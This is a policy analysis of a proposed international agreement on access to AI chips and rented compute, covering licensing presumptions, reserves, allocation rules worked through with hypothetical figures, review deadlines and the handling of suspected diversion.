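Explanations help most when the other side can fix the problem. Anthropic added a filter against the reported bypass, and the US government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). But Anthropic, as an American company, could work directly with American officials, who might give a foreign ministry less attention. This clause also sets no standard for the reasons, so "our own customers come first" would be an acceptable answer.

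Under the presumption of approval, a supplier may refuse a compliant party only for reasons connected with the agreement. This rules out country caps, because a cap blocks orders above the annual limit whatever the buyer has done. It also rules out political conditions, though these can be hard to recognise. Dennis and colleagues note that pressure which looks harmful to a state seeking self-determination may look beneficial to the state applying it. For example, a supplier might sell chips on condition that the buyer does not rent them to Chinese companies. This condition helps to enforce the agreement if China is outside it, but serves only the supplier's rivalry with China if China is a compliant party.

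The United States already requires exporters to put home customers first, though only for sales to China and Macau. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To have an order considered case by case, an exporter must certify that it will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. A government that imposed these terms on a compliant party would violate the presumption, because a shortage at home is not evidence of misconduct by the buyer. A chip company could still choose to serve its largest American customer first, because the agreement binds only governments.

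Under the reserve clause, the agreement's agency would own chips or hold contracts for cloud capacity, and allocate them to compliant parties whose orders had failed. This would weaken a collective refusal more than any rule on licensing, because the buyer would no longer depend entirely on the governments refusing it. But the government of the country hosting the chips could cut their power. The host would need to promise not to interfere, and the agency would be wise to divide the reserve among several countries.

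A duty to supply would require a supplier state to ensure that compliant parties could buy a stated quantity or share of chips. Suspicion would no longer justify a refusal. Suppliers would almost certainly insist on a security exception like the one in trade law. Few would sign if reviewers decided when the exception applied, but letting each supplier decide for itself would leave the duty with little force.

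### How chips differ from uranium and chemicals

Inspectors can test a uranium sample to distinguish fuel for most power reactors, which is enriched to less than 5 per cent, from weapons material, which is enriched to around 90. Thiodiglycol must go through a chemical reaction before it becomes mustard gas. An AI chip can be switched from a peaceful use to a prohibited one without any physical change, so an access clause has to define peaceful use by what the chip is computing. Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors establish whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and then apply limits to the training. Their ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in general use. Many buyers would consider that kind of training peaceful. The clause would therefore have to refer to the agreement's thresholds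 and specify who could change them, or a state's liberty might shrink after it joined.

At half their peak speed, 20,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An annual inspection would be useless against a run that short, so a state's good standing would have to depend on continuous monitoring. That is a larger concession than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards require of most states.

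Chips also lose their value quickly, while uranium in a reserve stays usable for decades, so delay does more harm with chips. If chips are useful for four years, an eight-month wait for a licence uses up a sixth of their working life. A reserve of chips would need constant restocking, and rented capacity that the provider had to keep up to date would probably serve better. A duty to supply would have to specify performance relative to the current generation, or suppliers could meet it with old stock. The January rule for China already distinguishes by generation. Officials consider orders for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024, but presume against approving anything faster.

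A treaty duty on governments does not cover decisions that companies make themselves. This matters more for AI chips than for chemicals. A dye works turned away by one chemical firm can often try another, but buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer sellers to choose from, and these may be more cautious than the law requires. Under the November rule, according to Katten, a seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers. A small operator with poor records may therefore be turned away without any official having refused the sale. The June order had a similar effect. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. One remedy would be to let a buyer's government ask the supplier's government for a ruling before the buyer places an order,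 so that companies had an official answer to rely on.

Buyers of reactor fuel and thiodiglycol can usually find the goods once they have a licence, but while chips are in short supply, a licensed buyer may still have to wait for them. A clause that covered only licences would leave companies to decide who gets the chips, and they would tend to favour their largest customers, many of them in supplier states. Importing states would therefore need a rule on allocating chips as well as one on licence refusals.

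Users can also be thousands of kilometres from the chips, which could help importing states because a university can rent computing without importing anything. But a provider can end rented access in hours, whereas a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to disable the models immediately. A clause that covered only hardware sales would not prevent such cutoffs.

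The law has been unclear on whether renting out chips counts as exporting them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider sends nothing to the user. The November rule departs from that guidance. A compute agreement should therefore state that its right of access covers rented computing, and require notice before a supplier ends it. The rule gives data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence. An agreement could likewise require 90 days' notice in ordinary cases, and let suppliers act at once in an emergency and give their reasons afterwards.

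### A hypothetical order for 20,000 chips

Suppose that a compliant importing state orders 20,000 chips for a national computing centre in a year when manufacturers make 5 million chips and customers want 8 million. Customers in supplier states want 4 million of the 8 million. The figures are invented to show how the allocation rules work.

| Rule | Home customers receive | All other customers receive | This buyer receives |
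|---|---|---|---|
| Home customers first | 4 million | 1 million | 5,000 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 12,500 |
| Other customers in full | 1 million | 4 million | 20,000 |

If home customers come first, the remaining million chips cover a quarter of what everyone else ordered, so the buyer gets 5,000. If every customer instead gets the same fraction of its order, five-eighths, the buyer gets 12,500. Home customers would then get 1.5 million fewer chips and would complain to their governments.

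The buyer's additional 7,500 chips are only 0.15 per cent of the year's output, about half a day's production, so suppliers could easily provide them. Equal shares would take many more chips because every foreign customer benefits, including large companies in rich importing states. Suppose instead that only compliant parties with small orders qualified, and that together they wanted 400,000 chips. Filling five-eighths of their orders instead of a quarter would take 150,000 chips from home customers, less than 4 per cent of what those customers wanted. An allocation rule this limited is much more likely to be accepted than equal shares for all.

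If the right were only a liberty, the buyer would still get 5,000 chips. A duty to give reasons would add an explanation but no more chips. The presumption of approval might change nothing either, if companies put home customers first without any government telling them to. A reserve of 1 per cent of output would hold 50,000 chips, enough to cover the 15,000 missing from this order and the same shortfall in two others. A duty to supply compliant parties in full would give the buyer all 20,000, but if every foreign customer had the same right, home customers would receive only a quarter of their orders. An actual shortage would not match these figures exactly, because sellers would raise prices and some customers would drop out.

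### One refusal, from notice to remedy

Suppose the agreement contains the presumption, a reserve and equal shares for small compliant buyers, so the computing centre can expect 12,500 chips. The exporter applies for a licence, which counts as granted if the supplier government does not answer within 30 days.

On day 30 the government refuses. In its notice, it alleges that 1,000 chips from an earlier order are missing from the centre's declared stock and may have gone to a company outside the agreement. The buyer's government can answer this specific allegation, which it could not do if the notice cited only national security. It replies that the chips are in a second building. The two governments have fifteen days to talk, and on day 45 the buyer's government asks for a review.

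Three reviewers, none of them from either state, have sixty days to review the refusal, which stays in force during the review. The agency's inspectors count the chips in both buildings, compare serial numbers with the register and examine the centre's customer records. If chips are missing, the reviewers uphold the refusal, and the buyer can apply again once it has accounted for them. If the inspectors find all 1,000, the reviewers report on day 105 that the refusal was unjustified, and the supplier then has fifteen days to issue the licence.

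By day 120 the centre has lost about 8 per cent of the chips' four-year working life, even though it was right. Without deadlines the loss could be much greater. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links under the November rule, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He says lenders will wait if a borrower cannot tell them when its chips will arrive. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the fairest default is probably to leave the refusal in place but give the buyer computing time on the reserve's chips.

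The remedy should put the buyer where it would have been without the refusal. By day 120 the manufacturer has sold the original 12,500 chips to somebody else, and a licence alone would send the centre to the back of the queue. The agreement should therefore let the centre keep its place and take its chips, which amount to less than one day's output, from the next production run.

If the supplier still refuses, the reviewers can't force it to ship. The agreement could release other suppliers from any promise to consult the refusing government before selling, and the reserve could lend capacity in the meantime. These remedies work only if another supplier has comparable chips or the reserve has capacity to lend. With so few manufacturers, the reserve may matter more than the right to buy elsewhere.

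### A party under suspicion

Several importing states are already under suspicion without any finding against them. The November rule made five more countries subject to licences because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Much of the suspicion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports allegations that the company's regional subsidiaries passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is co-operating with American inspections. Indonesian officials who searched the company's local subsidiary found unused server racks without the expected chips.

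Under a presumption of approval, a supplier could reasonably refuse Megaspeed while the inquiry continued, since empty racks are evidence that reviewers can examine. Megaspeed's case would not justify refusing a Malaysian university. The supplier could keep a licence requirement for the whole country, provided officials answered by the deadline and judged each buyer on its own record.

The bureau also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. An agreement would need a test of tolerance, and a sensible one is whether a government investigates credible reports of evasion. Indonesia searched the subsidiary during an inquiry that the FBI had requested. Malaysia was checking whether imported chips had since left the country and, if so, whether lawfully. Thailand's vice-minister for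 commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres. On this evidence none of the three looks indifferent, though an investigation that never led to a prosecution would eventually stop counting in a government's favour.

The hardest situation is when inspectors can neither confirm nor dispel the suspicion. One solution is to let a supplier suspend sales for 90 days, and for another 90 if inspectors have found a discrepancy that the buyer cannot explain. After that, reviewers would treat continued refusal as unjustified. A careful cheat might go undetected for 180 days, as Syria's record with chemical inspectors suggests. The strongest objection to a duty to supply is that the supplier would then have to send chips to a buyer it believed was cheating. Under the presumption, it could still decline to ship.

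Deliveries in instalments would reduce the risk. The computing centre could receive its 12,500 chips in four lots of 3,125, with inspectors counting each lot before the next was released. If chips disappeared, the buyer would lose the rest of the order, but honest buyers would get their machines later than they wanted.

### Access resold to an outsider

Suppose the centre has all its chips, and an operator there rents 2,000 of them through a reseller to an AI company in a state outside the agreement. No chips cross a border, and a count would show none missing, yet the company could complete a forbidden training run in about twelve days.

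Something similar may already have happened. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the American think-tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk says, citing the White House, that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. This may have been legal, given the earlier American guidance on renting out computing power. A compute agreement would have to settle in advance whether such use is allowed.

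The agreement could ban all chip rentals to outsiders, which would give states a reason to join. Enforcing the ban would require finding out who really owns each customer. The American rule tries to do this, covering customers that train models for Chinese companies as well as those companies' foreign affiliates. Fedasiuk suggests that Brazil is a concern partly because its rules on disclosing who operates a business are less strict. Alternatively, the agreement could let outsiders rent monitored chips and forbid only the dangerous training. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which they must know anyway, and could spend less effort on company records. A rule about use seems the better basis for the agreement, with checks on customers only for large rentals.

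The threshold for those checks needs to be chosen carefully. The American threshold, about 760 H100s, applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so an outsider could rent 700 chips in each of ten unlinked centres, 7,000 in all, without reaching it. The centres would be hard to combine for one large training run, but each could do useful work separately. Limiting what one outsider may rent across a party's whole territory would close that gap, but governments would have to keep a national register of large customers.

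Once inspectors detect the forbidden run, the supplier should be able to stop further sales to the operator immediately, but not sales to a hospital or university elsewhere in the country. The operator's government might have 30 days to end the rental and hand over the customer records, and would lose its good standing only if it failed to act or had known all along. The supplier cannot take back chips it has already delivered, but they age quickly, so the threat of withholding replacements gives it leverage.

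The same limits should apply to cloud companies in supplier states. The November rule governs chips sent abroad, so a treaty modelled on it might restrict an importing state's data centres from serving an outsider while leaving those in supplier states free to do so. The outsider would still get its computing, and the importing state would lose the business.
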